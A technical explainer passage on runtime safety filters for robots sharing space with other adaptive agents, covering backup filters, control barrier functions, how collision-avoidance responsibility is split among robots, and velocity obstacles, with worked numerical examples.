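# Runtime safety filters when the other agents are also learning and adapting

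## What is a runtime safety filter, and what does it assume about others?

A runtime safety filter checks each action an autonomous system proposes while the system is running, and changes any action that could lead to a safety violation. Researchers have built such filters for drones, cars and walking robots. The controller that proposes the actions is called the task policy. It is often a neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in pursuit of a reward), and such networks rarely come with a proof that they will not crash the machine. The filter provides that proof separately, so engineers can retrain or replace the task policy without redoing the proof.

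When a robot shares a road or a warehouse with people and other robots, the filter's safety proof depends partly on assumptions about what they will do next, and they may be learning too.

### One control step

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, reviewed the main designs and found the same three parts in all of them. The monitor checks whether a proposed action preserves safety. The fallback policy is a second controller designed only to avoid failure, for example by braking. The intervention rule determines what the machine does when the monitor rejects an action. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the same three-part scheme to guardrails, the runtime checks on language-model agents. Stopping is a common fallback, but it is not always safe. They give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car already speeding towards an obstacle.

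Designers begin by writing down a failure set: the states the system must never enter, such as any state in which two robots overlap. One of the simplest filters that Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) describe in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* then repeats these steps at every control cycle:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The filter simulates the system under the task policy for one control interval, and under the fallback policy after that.
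3. The monitor accepts the proposal if the simulated path avoids the failure set throughout and ends in a region, such as standing still, where the fallback policy can hold the system indefinitely.
4. An accepted action goes to the motors unchanged. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. The filter verified one cycle earlier that the fallback would work from here.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second, can brake at 2 metres per second squared, and runs its filter every tenth of a second. It needs 1 metre to stop. If the task policy proposes to keep going, the robot will cover 0.2 metres before the next check, so the monitor accepts the proposal only when the wall is at least 1.2 metres away. At 1.3 metres, the monitor accepts. A tenth of a second later, the wall is 1.1 metres away, so the monitor rejects the same proposal and the robot brakes, stopping 10 centimetres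 from the wall.

Now put a person in place of the wall, walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The robot takes 1.1 seconds to come to rest, the person covers 1.65 metres in that time, and the monitor needs 2.85 metres of clearance. If the person might break into a run at 4 metres per second, it needs 5.6. The calculation now includes a quantity that no sensor can measure, namely how fast the person will move during the next second. (Even 5.6 metres rules out only collisions with a moving robot. A person can walk into a stationary one, and the designers have to decide whether that counts as a failure.)

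### The safe set

A filter's safe set is the set of states from which it can keep the system out of failure, given its assumptions. This set excludes some states that are not failures. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that make a safe set useful. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some sequence of controls keeps the system inside for all time. This means that safety is possible, but not that a given controller achieves it. A set is forward-invariant under a particular controller if every trajectory that starts inside stays inside while that controller runs.

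A filter gets from the first to the second by induction. The monitor accepts only actions after which the fallback policy still works. So at the next cycle there is at least one acceptable action, the one the fallback would take, and the same reasoning applies again. The robot may never use the fallback, but it must keep it available.

Hsu and colleagues turn this into a general theorem. If the monitor approves the fallback policy at the start, the filtered system satisfies

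$$x_k \notin \mathcal{F} \quad \text{for all } k \ge 0 \text{ and all } d_0, d_1, \ldots \in \mathcal{D},$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set, and $d$ stands for everything the model leaves open, including wind, worn motors and the actions of other agents. $\mathcal{D}$ is the range of values for $d$ that the designers allowed for. The theorem holds for every task policy, good or bad, fixed or changing. That is why researchers use filters to let robots practise by trial and error on real hardware. A robot's own learning cannot break its filter. Learning by anybody else enters through $d$, and there the theorem reaches exactly as far as $\mathcal{D}$ does.

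Ideally a filter would intervene only when it must. The least restrictive filter works with the largest safe set there is, and overrides only those actions that could take the system out of it at once. In principle engineers can compute it from the equation

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{ g(x),\ \max_{u} \min_{d \in \mathcal{D}} V\big(f(x,u,d)\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $g(x)$ measures the distance to failure and is negative inside the failure set, $u$ is the robot's action, and $f$ gives the next state. $V(x)$ is the closest the system will ever come to failure if the robot always acts as well as it can and the disturbance, choosing second, always does its worst. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set. The equation describes a game between the robot and an adversary, which suits settings with other agents, but solving it on a grid takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the number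 of state variables. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, and two cars, each with two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, have eight.

Practical filters therefore use a neural approximation of $V$ or a smaller safe set. Control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach danger, usually use a smaller safe set, which leaves the robot less freedom to act. Filters also differ in how they intervene. A filter that switches to the fallback at the edge of the safe set can make the robot jerk back and forth when the task policy keeps pushing outward, whereas one that searches for the permitted action closest to the proposed one gives smoother motion. Kim and colleagues compare filters by the states in which each leaves the task policy alone. They attribute much of the unnecessary intervention to the fact that many filters check whether the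 fallback manoeuvre would succeed, when continuing the task might also have been safe.

### When the others learn

Unlike wind, other drivers have goals. The standard model for several decision-makers in one environment is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and a transition function $T$. This function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and the actions of all the agents, so no agent controls the next state by itself.

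Consider what this looks like to agent $i$. If the others choose their actions $a_{-i}$ with probabilities $\pi_{-i}$, which may depend on the state, then agent $i$ experiences an environment with the transition probabilities

$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}).$$

When the other agents learn, $\pi_{-i}$ changes, and so does $P_i$, even though the physics in $T$ stays the same. This is called non-stationarity. In an example from Papoudakis and colleagues, two learners play rock-paper-scissors repeatedly. One comes to favour paper, the other learns to answer with scissors, the first adapts to the scissors, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Non-stationarity also affects an agent that has stopped learning. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected return can change while its own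 policy and the rules of the game stay fixed. *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026) treats an agent that faces an arbitrary opponent as a single agent moving through a succession of different environments.

The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that changes in the other agents' behavior can't be averaged out as noise, because they come from learning processes with structure that a simple noise model can't approximate. Some of those agents may be learning about the robot in particular.

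The formula is useful for a filter because it separates $T$ from $\pi_{-i}$. A safety proof that relies only on $T$ and on limits to the others' actions holds however $\pi_{-i}$ changes, whereas one that relies on $\pi_{-i}$ itself holds only while the relevant features of the others' behaviour stay the same.

### What a guarantee assumes about the other agents

A worst-case guarantee holds for every action the other agents could take within stated limits. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, write the idea in the language of Markov games. An action $a^i$ is safe in state $s$ if

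$$P(\Omega^{i*} \mid s, a^i, a^{-i}) = 1 \quad \text{for all } a^{-i} \in \mathcal{A}^{-i},$$

that is, if the next state lies in agent $i$'s largest safe set $\Omega^{i*}$ whatever the opponent does. The opponent's policy appears nowhere in the condition. Learning alone therefore cannot void the guarantee, because even the cleverest policy picks its actions from the same set $\mathcal{A}^{-i}$. What voids it is an action outside the set. In a simulation by Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, a person crossing a road can reach 2 metres per second along one axis on foot and 8 on a Segway. A worst-case filter with the pedestrian's limits promises nothing about the Segway rider. So the adaptation to worry about here is a gain in capability, such as new hardware or a manoeuvre the model left out.

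Assuming the worst of other agents makes a filter cautious and sometimes leaves it with no acceptable action. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) describes a filter in which each robot chooses its action assuming that all the others will choose the worst ones for safety. If even one robot can find an action that passes this test, the safety condition holds for the whole team, whatever the rest do. The condition limits the probability of a violation, since the robots' motion is also noisy and the worst case covers only the others' choices. If no robot can find such an action, a second rule has each robot stay close to a known safe joint policy and use no more than an equal share of the safety margin. This rule instead assumes that every robot keeps to its share.

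It makes the guarantee a cooperative one: it holds only if the other agents follow an agreed rule. Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *R3R*, offer a particularly clean case. Each robot broadcasts the trajectory to which it has committed itself, and that trajectory must end somewhere the robot can remain safely for ever. It may replace the trajectory only with one that stays clear of its neighbours' commitments. The robots also plan within a limited radius, which they fix by

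$$R^{\text{comm}} = 3R^{\text{plan}} + \delta,$$

where $R^{\text{comm}}$ is the communication range and $\delta$ the required separation. This ensures that whenever two trajectories could collide, the robot that plans later is close enough to hear the earlier one's broadcast. If all the robots comply, they stay safe for all time on local information alone. Simulations with up to 128 vehicles bore this out.

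Cooperative guarantees still hold under many kinds of learning. A robot in this scheme can rewrite its route planner every night, because the others rely only on its commitments. But if one robot learns to cut across a neighbour's committed path, the proof no longer holds for either of them. A learner rewarded for speed will drop the rule if it can, because the rule makes robots wait. The guarantee stands if learning changes only the task policy and a fixed filter enforces the rule on whatever that policy proposes.

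A statistical guarantee holds with a stated probability as long as behaviour follows the same distribution as the calibration data. Suppose engineers record a robot's largest error in predicting pedestrians' motion in each of 99 encounters, then use the 95th smallest of these errors as a safety margin. In the next encounter, the error will stay within that margin with a probability of at least 95%, provided the encounter is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) explicitly assumes that the robot's actions do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. According to the paper, this is approximately true of a self-driving car cautious enough to leave pedestrians' behaviour unaffected.

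This kind is the easiest of the three to invalidate, because almost any change in the other agents' behavior will do it, even a friendly one. In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) describe how the robot can cause the change itself, which they call an endogenous distribution shift. Engineers calibrate a margin on encounters with the old controller, then install a new controller that respects the margin. The other agents respond to the new controller, so the margin is based on encounters that no longer occur. Recalibrating does not obviously fix the problem, because new data lead to a new policy, which changes the data again (*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, 2025).

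An opponent who gains from the robot's mistakes is harder to guard against. A statistical guarantee allows rare failures even when all its assumptions hold, and such an opponent has a strong incentive to find the situations that cause those failures and make them happen more often.

### Safety and progress

So far "safe" has meant only that no violation occurs. *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) borrows from temporal logic the distinction between a safety property (something bad never happens) and a liveness property (something good eventually happens). For robots, liveness, or progress, usually means reaching a goal. Safety and liveness need separate proofs. *Rules of the Road* (2020) proves that vehicles never collide if they all follow its driving protocol, but notes that they could also avoid collisions by stopping forever, so it must also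 show that every vehicle reaches its destination.

Filters favor safety over progress by design, which can make a robot too cautious even when the other agents aren't adapting. A robot that plans for the worst a crowd might do may find no acceptable path and stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe moment to merge onto a moderately busy highway.

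When others adapt, a filtered car can lose either its safety or its ability to make progress while keeping the other. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way can repeatedly pull out in front of it. If its guarantee is a worst-case one and they stay within the assumed limits, the car never crashes, but it may never get across the junction. A car with a statistical margin can become less safe instead. If pedestrians gradually start stepping off the kerb later and closer to the car, the chance of a collision on each trip rises above the figure its engineers calculated. The car still completes its trips on time, so the problem doesn't show up in its delivery records.

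## How do control barrier functions divide collision avoidance among robots?

A safety filter can stop a robot short of a wall by simulating a braking manoeuvre at every step. A control barrier function (CBF) replaces the simulation with an inequality that the proposed action must satisfy. When two robots approach each other, the inequality depends on both of their actions, so neither robot can check it without knowing or assuming something about the other. Engineers therefore have to decide how much each robot will do to avoid the collision.

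### The condition and the filter built on it

A CBF is a function $h$ of the state that is nonnegative where the system is safe. Take two robots on a line that must stay at least 1 metre apart, and let $h$ be the gap between them minus 1 metre. When they are 3 metres apart, $h = 2$. An action is acceptable if it keeps

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha(h),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Far from danger, $h$ may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as $h$ does, and at $h = 0$ it is zero.

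Engineers often choose $\alpha(h) = \alpha h$ with a positive constant $\alpha$, and then the safety proof takes one line:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} h\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot h + \alpha h\right) \ge 0.$$

Since $e^{\alpha t} h$ never decreases, $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$, so $h$ stays positive if it starts positive. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), a standard reference for the method, uses a more general version of this comparison for barriers that grow to infinity at the edge of the safe set.

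The proof assumes that an acceptable action exists, so a function $h$ counts as a CBF only if, in every safe state, some action within the robot's limits satisfies the inequality. Although a plausible $h$ is easy to write down, checking that it has this property is hard for a complicated machine.

For most robot models the next step is simple, because the control $u$ enters the equations of motion linearly: $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. By the chain rule, $\dot h$ is then linear in $u$ too, and the condition cuts the space of actions in two along a flat boundary. The filter solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem with a squared cost and linear constraints:

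$$\min_u \ \|u - u^{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h) \ge 0.$$

If the task policy's proposed action $u^{\text{task}}$ satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the nearest action that does. For a robot moving across a floor towards an obstacle, that action slows the approach but keeps the sideways motion the task policy proposed.

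Outside users can even supply the task policy. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a laboratory of small robots that such users control remotely, with a filter of this kind between their commands and the motors. In one demonstration, ten robots swapped positions with the filter running.

### Two robots in one inequality

On a plane, let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the positions of two robots and $R$ the distance they must keep. A common choice is

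$$h_{ij} = \|p_i - p_j\|^2 - R^2.$$

If each robot controls its velocity directly, so that $\dot p_i = u_i$, differentiating gives the pairwise constraint

$$2(p_i - p_j)^\top (u_i - u_j) \ge -\alpha h_{ij}.$$

The collision-avoidance constraint contains the two robots' velocities only as the difference $u_i - u_j$, so whether robot $i$'s velocity is acceptable depends on the velocity robot $j$ is choosing at the same moment.

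Real robots control acceleration, which does not appear in $\dot h_{ij}$ at all. Designers then differentiate a second time. Jankovic and Santillo (2020), in *Collision Avoidance and Liveness of Multi-agent Systems with CBF-based Controllers*, require $\ddot h + l_1 \dot h + l_0 h \ge 0$ for suitable positive constants, which becomes

$$c_{ij} + 2(p_i - p_j)^\top (u_i - u_j) \ge 0.$$

Here $u$ stands for acceleration, and $c_{ij}$ collects everything that depends only on the current positions and velocities. The coupling is the same.

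The choice of $h$ can itself assume cooperation. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, base theirs on stopping distance. If the robots can brake at $a_i$ and $a_j$, they may approach each other at no more than

$$\sqrt{2(a_i + a_j)\big(\|p_i - p_j\| - R\big)}.$$

If two robots are 3 metres apart, must stay at least 1 metre apart, and can each brake at 1 metre per second squared, their closing speed can be at most about 2.8 metres per second. This limit uses the sum $a_i + a_j$, so it depends on both robots braking. If only one brakes at that speed, they need 4 metres to stop closing, but they have only 2 metres before they reach the minimum separation.

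Cai, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning through Decentralized Multiple Control Barrier Functions*, give each learning agent two barriers for this reason. The cooperative barrier applies to other agents and uses the sum of both agents' braking. The non-cooperative barrier uses only the agent's own braking, which lowers the limit in the example to 2 metres per second. They tested both barriers on two simulated patrol robots among three obstacles. With the filter, the average reward was high from the start of training, while the unfiltered learners took about 3,200 episodes to converge. The reward depended heavily on keeping a safe distance, so the filter was bound to help. Their derivation also assumes that the non-cooperative object stands still, so the barrier covers a pillar but not a robot that keeps moving toward the agent.

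### One program for the team, or one for each robot

The most direct way to handle the coupling is to solve for everybody at once. A central computer collects all the proposed actions and finds the joint action closest to them that satisfies every pairwise constraint. Nobody has to fix shares in advance, because the solver works out who should give way. On the line, call the robots A and B and take $\alpha = 1$. Their speeds towards each other must then satisfy

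$$v_A + v_B \le h = 2.$$

If robots A and B both have a desired speed of 2 metres per second, the central program slows each to 1. If A's desired speed is 2 and B's is 0, the program leaves both speeds unchanged.

This arrangement has practical drawbacks. With thirty robots, the computer must account for 435 pairs, and every robot must send it an intended action and then carry out the action it sends back. If one robot does something else, the guarantee fails for all the robots near it.

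In a decentralized filter, each robot solves its own small program, and the pairwise constraint has to be split so that two separate promises add up to the joint one. The simplest split is into halves:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}c_{ij} + 2(p_i - p_j)^\top u_i \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}c_{ij} - 2(p_i - p_j)^\top u_j \ge 0.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives back the joint constraint. Each inequality contains only one robot's action, so neither robot needs to know what the other intends. In the example on a line, the inequalities are $v_A \le h/2$ and $v_B \le h/2$, which limit each robot to 1 metre per second at the start. If both robots always drive at their limits, then $\dot h = -h$ and $h = 2e^{-t}$. The margin is 0.74 metres after one second and 0.10 metres after three, and it never reaches zero.

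Equal shares restrict robots more than necessary. When A's controller commands 2 metres per second and B's commands zero, A's filter still limits A to 1 metre per second, because A cannot use B's unused half.

It might seem safer for each robot to take the whole burden, as a defensive driver does. Jankovic and Santillo examine this policy too, and it can fail even with two robots that both follow it. Each robot checks the constraint as if the other's acceleration were zero. The two checks add up to

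$$2c_{ij} + 2(p_i - p_j)^\top (u_i - u_j) \ge 0,$$

which has $2c_{ij}$ where the joint constraint has $c_{ij}$. When $c_{ij}$ is positive, it is an allowance for closing in, and each robot spends all of it. In their simulation the two robots collided while both were accelerating, each having judged that there was room. (For robots that control velocity directly, the same mistake only doubles $\alpha$, and they stay safe.)

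### When one robot ignores its share

The half-share guarantee is a cooperative one. Suppose A drives on at 2 metres per second while B keeps to its rule and uses its full half-share, $h/2$. Then

$$\dot h = -2 - \tfrac{h}{2}, \qquad h(t) = 6e^{-t/2} - 4,$$

and $h$ reaches zero at $t = 2\ln 1.5$, about 0.81 seconds. By then A has covered 1.62 metres and B 0.38. B never exceeded its limit, and it has slowed to a stop exactly as its rule requires, but the gap is down to 1 metre and is still closing at 2 metres per second. From here the rule tells B to back away at half the size of the violation, which is far too slow. If the robots were points, they would meet less than 0.6 seconds later.

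More caution of the same kind would not have kept B safe. Even if B had stood still from the beginning, the margin would have lasted only one second instead of 0.81 seconds.

What would help is information about A. Suppose B measures A's velocity and takes on whatever A leaves undone, so that its limit becomes

$$v_B \le h - v_A = h - 2.$$

This limit is zero at the start, so B must stop at once. As $h$ shrinks, the limit turns negative and B has to reverse. If B moves exactly at the limit, the total closing speed is again $h$, and $h = 2e^{-t}$, as if both had cooperated. B's reversing speed is $2(1 - e^{-t})$, which is 1.26 metres per second after one second and approaches 2.

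B therefore needs to be able to reverse at 2 metres per second, A's full speed, and it needs clear space behind it, because after five seconds it has backed up 8 metres. If B's top speed in reverse is only 1 metre per second, it reaches that limit after 0.69 seconds, when $h = 1$. The gap then closes at 1 metre per second, and the margin is gone one second later.

B no longer relies on A to cooperate, but it needs a current measurement of A's velocity and must be at least as fast as A. If B cannot measure that velocity and plans for A's top speed instead, it is using a worst-case filter and will back away even when A is standing still.

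Robot A could keep driving like this only if its task policy ran without a safety filter, or if learning had changed the share of collision avoidance that its filter enforces. A filter with a fixed half share would reduce A's requested speed to 1 metre per second.

Santillo and Jankovic (2020), in *Collision Free Navigation with Interacting, Non-Communicating Obstacles*, build a general controller from the idea of measuring the neighbour. Each robot solves the whole team's program by itself, using zeros for the other robots' unknown intentions, and executes its own part of the answer. It then compares the acceleration it computed for each neighbour with the one it observed, and treats the difference as a known disturbance at the next step. For two robots, they prove that the barrier falls below zero by at most an amount proportional to the sampling interval, and a similar bound holds if the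 other robot isn't cooperating. However, their model doesn't limit acceleration, so the robot that takes over can always do what the program requires, unlike B in the example.

Jankovic and Santillo compared these policies in 100 random simulations with five robots, each 4 units across, in a circular arena. The starting points and destinations were the same for each policy. The overlaps below are calculated from the lowest recorded barrier values.

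| Policy | Mean time to destinations | Deepest overlap between two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Central program | 13.0 s | under 0.001 |
| Each robot takes the full burden | 17.4 s | 0.37 |
| Half-shares | 17.3 s | 0.20 |
| Predict, observe and correct | 12.8 s | 0.002 |

The times exclude a few runs in which robots that took full or half responsibility for avoidance blocked each other and never arrived. The tiny overlap under the central program comes from updating the controls only every 50 milliseconds, and it disappeared with faster updates. The correcting policy does about as well as the central program without any communication, although nobody has proved a general guarantee for it with more than two robots.

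Some robots in the half-share runs overlapped even though every robot followed the rule. In 32 of the 100 runs, some robot at some point had no action that satisfied all its constraints, a condition called infeasibility. Jankovic and Santillo show how this causes a collision with three robots. One stands still while two others pass it from opposite directions. The stationary robot cannot move away from both, so it cannot do its full share of the avoidance, and braking does not help because it is already stopped. The passing robots move as if it will do its full share, and they hit it. B's trouble with A can therefore arise even when no robot defects.

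### Unequal shares

Identical robots can split the collision-avoidance constraint equally, but the proof holds for any split whose shares add up to one. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt divide the constraint in proportion to each robot's maximum acceleration. A robot that can accelerate at 3 metres per second squared therefore takes three quarters of the constraint when it meets one that can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared. Robots that don't know their neighbours' limits estimate them from local measurements.

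The effect of a larger share depends on the sign of $c_{ij}$. When $c_{ij}$ is positive, the robots have room to approach each other, and the robot with the larger share may use more of that room. When $c_{ij}$ is negative, the pair must accelerate apart, and the robot with the larger share must contribute more of that acceleration.

*Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides collision avoidance within teams that mix five types of robot, from ones that can accelerate in any direction to car-like ones that cannot reverse. Its filter gives a larger share to robots that can easily return to their intended motion, then adjusts the split so that neither robot in a pair gets more than it can physically do. Its theorem assumes that every robot enforces its share, every robot's program always has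 a solution, and every pair starts in the safe set.

With 30 robots, sharing the burden of avoidance equally left a robot without an acceptable action at 3.48% of control steps, and adjusting the shares cut this to 1.92%. Most of the gain went to the robots that can only drive forwards, whose rate fell from 13.47% to 6.62%. In the same setting, 89.6% of robots reached their goals, with about five violations of the safety distance per trial. Without a filter, 87.1% reached them, but with about 60 violations per trial. A filter that treated every neighbour as a worst-case obstacle got roughly 1% of the robots to their goals. That comparison is the best argument for sharing the burden, at least among robots whose engineers control all the filters.

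Each robot's share of the avoidance in this scheme depends on the difference between its intended and current velocity. A robot whose task policy requests exactly its current velocity gets a share of zero, before the adjustment for what its neighbour can do. The robots still stay safe because the neighbour's share rises to match. But a task policy that learns in such a team could learn to request velocities that leave the avoidance to others, without ever breaking the rule.

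Other methods assign each avoidance constraint outright. *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues, 2026) solves a group-wide optimisation problem to decide which robot enforces which constraint. Each robot then ignores the constraints it was not assigned, which removes redundant swerving and saves computation. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) assigns responsibility by auction. Removing the redundancy creates a risk if one robot stops complying, because its neighbour may have no constraint left for avoiding it.

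### Shares learned from human drivers

No engineer can assign shares to human drivers, who already have their own habits about who gives way. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, estimate those habits from recorded traffic. They start from an equal split among $N$ agents and add a correction $\gamma_i(x)$ that depends on the scene:

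$$\nabla_{x_i} h \cdot g_i u_i + \frac{1}{N}\big(\alpha(h) + \nabla h \cdot f\big) \ge \gamma_i(x), \qquad \sum_i \gamma_i(x) \ge 0.$$

A positive $\gamma_i$ tightens agent $i$'s constraint, giving it more responsibility. Summing the constraints over all agents gives the central condition, because the corrections add up to at least zero. As before, the proof requires every agent to satisfy its own constraint.

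A neural network was trained to choose $\gamma$ so that the drivers in nuScenes, a public driving dataset, would have satisfied their constraints. That condition alone does not determine $\gamma$, because a driver who slows down may have had to or may simply have wanted to. The training therefore also pushed $\gamma$ as high as the recorded behaviour allowed. In line with common sense, the resulting values make a car behind more responsible than the car in front, and make a car waiting at a junction responsible for not obstructing one that is already crossing.

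They then tested the filter in 120 simulated ten-second scenarios, on a car whose task policy they had made deliberately aggressive. Safety violations occurred in 0.833% of cases with the learned shares, 2.5% with equal shares and 0.833% with a worst-case filter. With the learned shares, the car covered nearly as much distance as with equal shares, and about 6% more than with the worst-case filter. If the percentages count scenarios, there was one violation each with the learned shares and the worst-case filter and three with equal shares, which is too few to rank the methods on safety.

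In recordings held back for validation, the drivers' actions broke the learned constraint 9.51% of the time, whereas the theorem's guarantee assumes they never do. The network also learned from how people drive around other people, and they may drive differently around an automated car once they know how it responds.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility differently, as an agent's willingness to depart from what it wanted to do. They keep the joint constraint whole and put a weight on each agent in the central program's cost:

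$$\min_{u_1, \ldots, u_N} \ \sum_i \gamma_i \|u_i - u_i^{\text{task}}\|^2, \qquad \sum_i \gamma_i = 1.$$

An agent with a lower weight takes more responsibility, because the model penalises it less for departing from its desired motion. Suppose A and B both want to drive at 2 metres per second when $h = 2$, so together they must slow down by 2 metres per second. With equal weights, each slows by 1. With a weight of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on B, A slows by 1.5 and B by 0.5. The full model has small extra terms that hardly change this result, and it lets agents violate the constraint for a penalty. Remy and colleagues intend the model mainly for explaining recorded behaviour, so they accept losing the safety guarantee.

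A single set of weights for each scene is too rigid, because in the same situation one driver will yield and another will not. Remy, Chang and Leung (2026) instead learn a probability distribution over the weights in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*. This describes people better, but it is awkward for a decentralized filter, which has to act on one split at a time. If the car's filter and the other driver each assume the other will do most of the avoiding, their shares add up to less than the total avoidance required.

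### Barriers that neural networks learn together

Engineers can also leave the split unwritten. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, train two neural networks together: one is the controller, and the other is a barrier function $h_i(s_i, o_i)$ of the agent's own state $s_i$ and its observation $o_i$ of nearby agents. The barrier must be nonnegative at the start and negative in dangerous states, and wherever it is nonnegative it must satisfy

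$$\underbrace{\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial s_i}\,\dot s_i}_{\text{own motion}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial h_i}{\partial o_i}\,\dot o_i}_{\text{change in surroundings}} \ge -\alpha(h_i).$$

If all the agents satisfy these conditions, every $h_i$ stays nonnegative and no agent enters a dangerous state. The proof applies the single-robot argument to each agent in turn. Qin and colleagues call the conditions a contract that all agents must respect.

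The rate $\dot o_i$ at which an agent's surroundings change depends on what its neighbours do. During training, the neighbours ran the same kind of controller, and the networks learned how much each agent should do to avoid collisions. No formula fixes these shares. If one agent later retrains alone, $\dot o_i$ changes for every agent near it, and their barrier conditions can fail even though their own networks have not changed.

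The contract is also not guaranteed to hold when every robot keeps the same networks, because training checks the conditions only on sampled states. Qin and colleagues state that they cannot guarantee complete safety in testing. Their error bound is statistical, and they try to meet its assumption by repeatedly collecting new data with the latest controller until the process converges.

The method scaled well in simulation. The researchers trained the networks on 8 drones, then copied them to as many as 1,024. In a maze, the safety rate (the average share of time an agent spends out of danger) was 99.99% with 8 drones and 99.56% with 1,024. At the lower rate, between four and five of the 1,024 drones were, on average, too close to something at any given moment.

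Part of that performance came from a run-time correction. When a drone's proposed action broke the barrier condition, the software repeatedly adjusted the action to reduce the violation. With 1,024 drones in the maze, it did this at about 17% of steps. Without the correction, the safety rate fell to 97.41%, or about 27 drones in danger at a time. Because the correction uses the neighbours' observed motion, it can make up for some of what they fail to do, as B did by measuring A's velocity. It stops after a fixed number of attempts, even if it has not found an action that satisfies the condition.

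## What do reciprocal velocity obstacles guarantee when only some agents reciprocate?

Equally shared control barrier functions limit how fast each of two robots may approach the other. Reciprocal velocity obstacles instead compute a change in velocity that would take the robots past each other and assign half of it to each robot. If one robot doesn't make its half, the other can measure the shortfall at the next update and correct again. Whether that correction prevents a collision depends on how much time is left before impact.

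### The velocity obstacle

A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities at which an agent would collide with another agent within a chosen time if the other agent kept its velocity. Ships' navigators used the same construction by 1903, and Paolo Fiorini and Zvi Shiller named it the velocity obstacle in 1993.

Take two disc-shaped robots, A and B. They collide when their centres come closer than $r$, the sum of their radii, so we can shrink A to a point and enlarge B to radius $r$. Let $p$ be B's position relative to A and $v = v_A - v_B$ A's velocity relative to B. The relative velocities that lead to a collision within $\tau$ seconds are

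$$VO^\tau = \{\, v : \|p - t v\| < r \ \text{ for some } 0 \le t \le \tau \,\}.$$

On a plane of velocities, this set is a cone that opens towards B, with sides tangent to the enlarged disc. The time limit replaces the tip of the cone with a rounded front, because a slow robot would not reach B within $\tau$ seconds. Adding $v_B$ to every point gives the velocities that A itself must avoid.

Suppose both robots have a radius of 0.5 metres, so $r = 1$. Their centres are 5 metres apart, they are driving straight at each other at 1.5 metres per second each, and they look 4 seconds ahead. The relative velocity of 3 metres per second lies on the axis of the cone. The sides of the cone make an angle $\theta$ with the axis, where $\sin\theta = 1/5$, so the nearest side is $3 \times 1/5 = 0.6$ metres per second away. This is the smallest change of relative velocity that avoids the collision, and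 it is almost entirely sideways. Braking would take a change of 2 metres per second. (In a perfectly head-on meeting, left and right are equally good. Assume that B is very slightly off the line, so that the shortest way out takes each robot to its own right.)

Garg and colleagues describe a safety filter for learning robots that moves any proposed velocity inside the velocity obstacle back out of it. They call it a heuristic without formal guarantees, since a neighbour that makes its own decisions may not keep a constant velocity, but add that methods with similar assumptions have worked well in practice. Wang and colleagues object that the constant-velocity assumption severely limits a robot's control options.

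### Why two careful robots can zigzag

The constant-velocity assumption fails even when both robots are trying to avoid a collision. In the example, A assumes that B will keep its velocity, so A changes its own by the full 0.6. B does the same in the opposite direction. Together they change the relative velocity by 1.2, twice what they needed.

At the next update, A detects that B has swerved. If B keeps to its new course, A can safely return to its old one, which leads more directly to its goal. B makes the same calculation, so both turn back at once and are on a collision course again. They can keep swerving and turning back from one update to the next while the distance between them shrinks.

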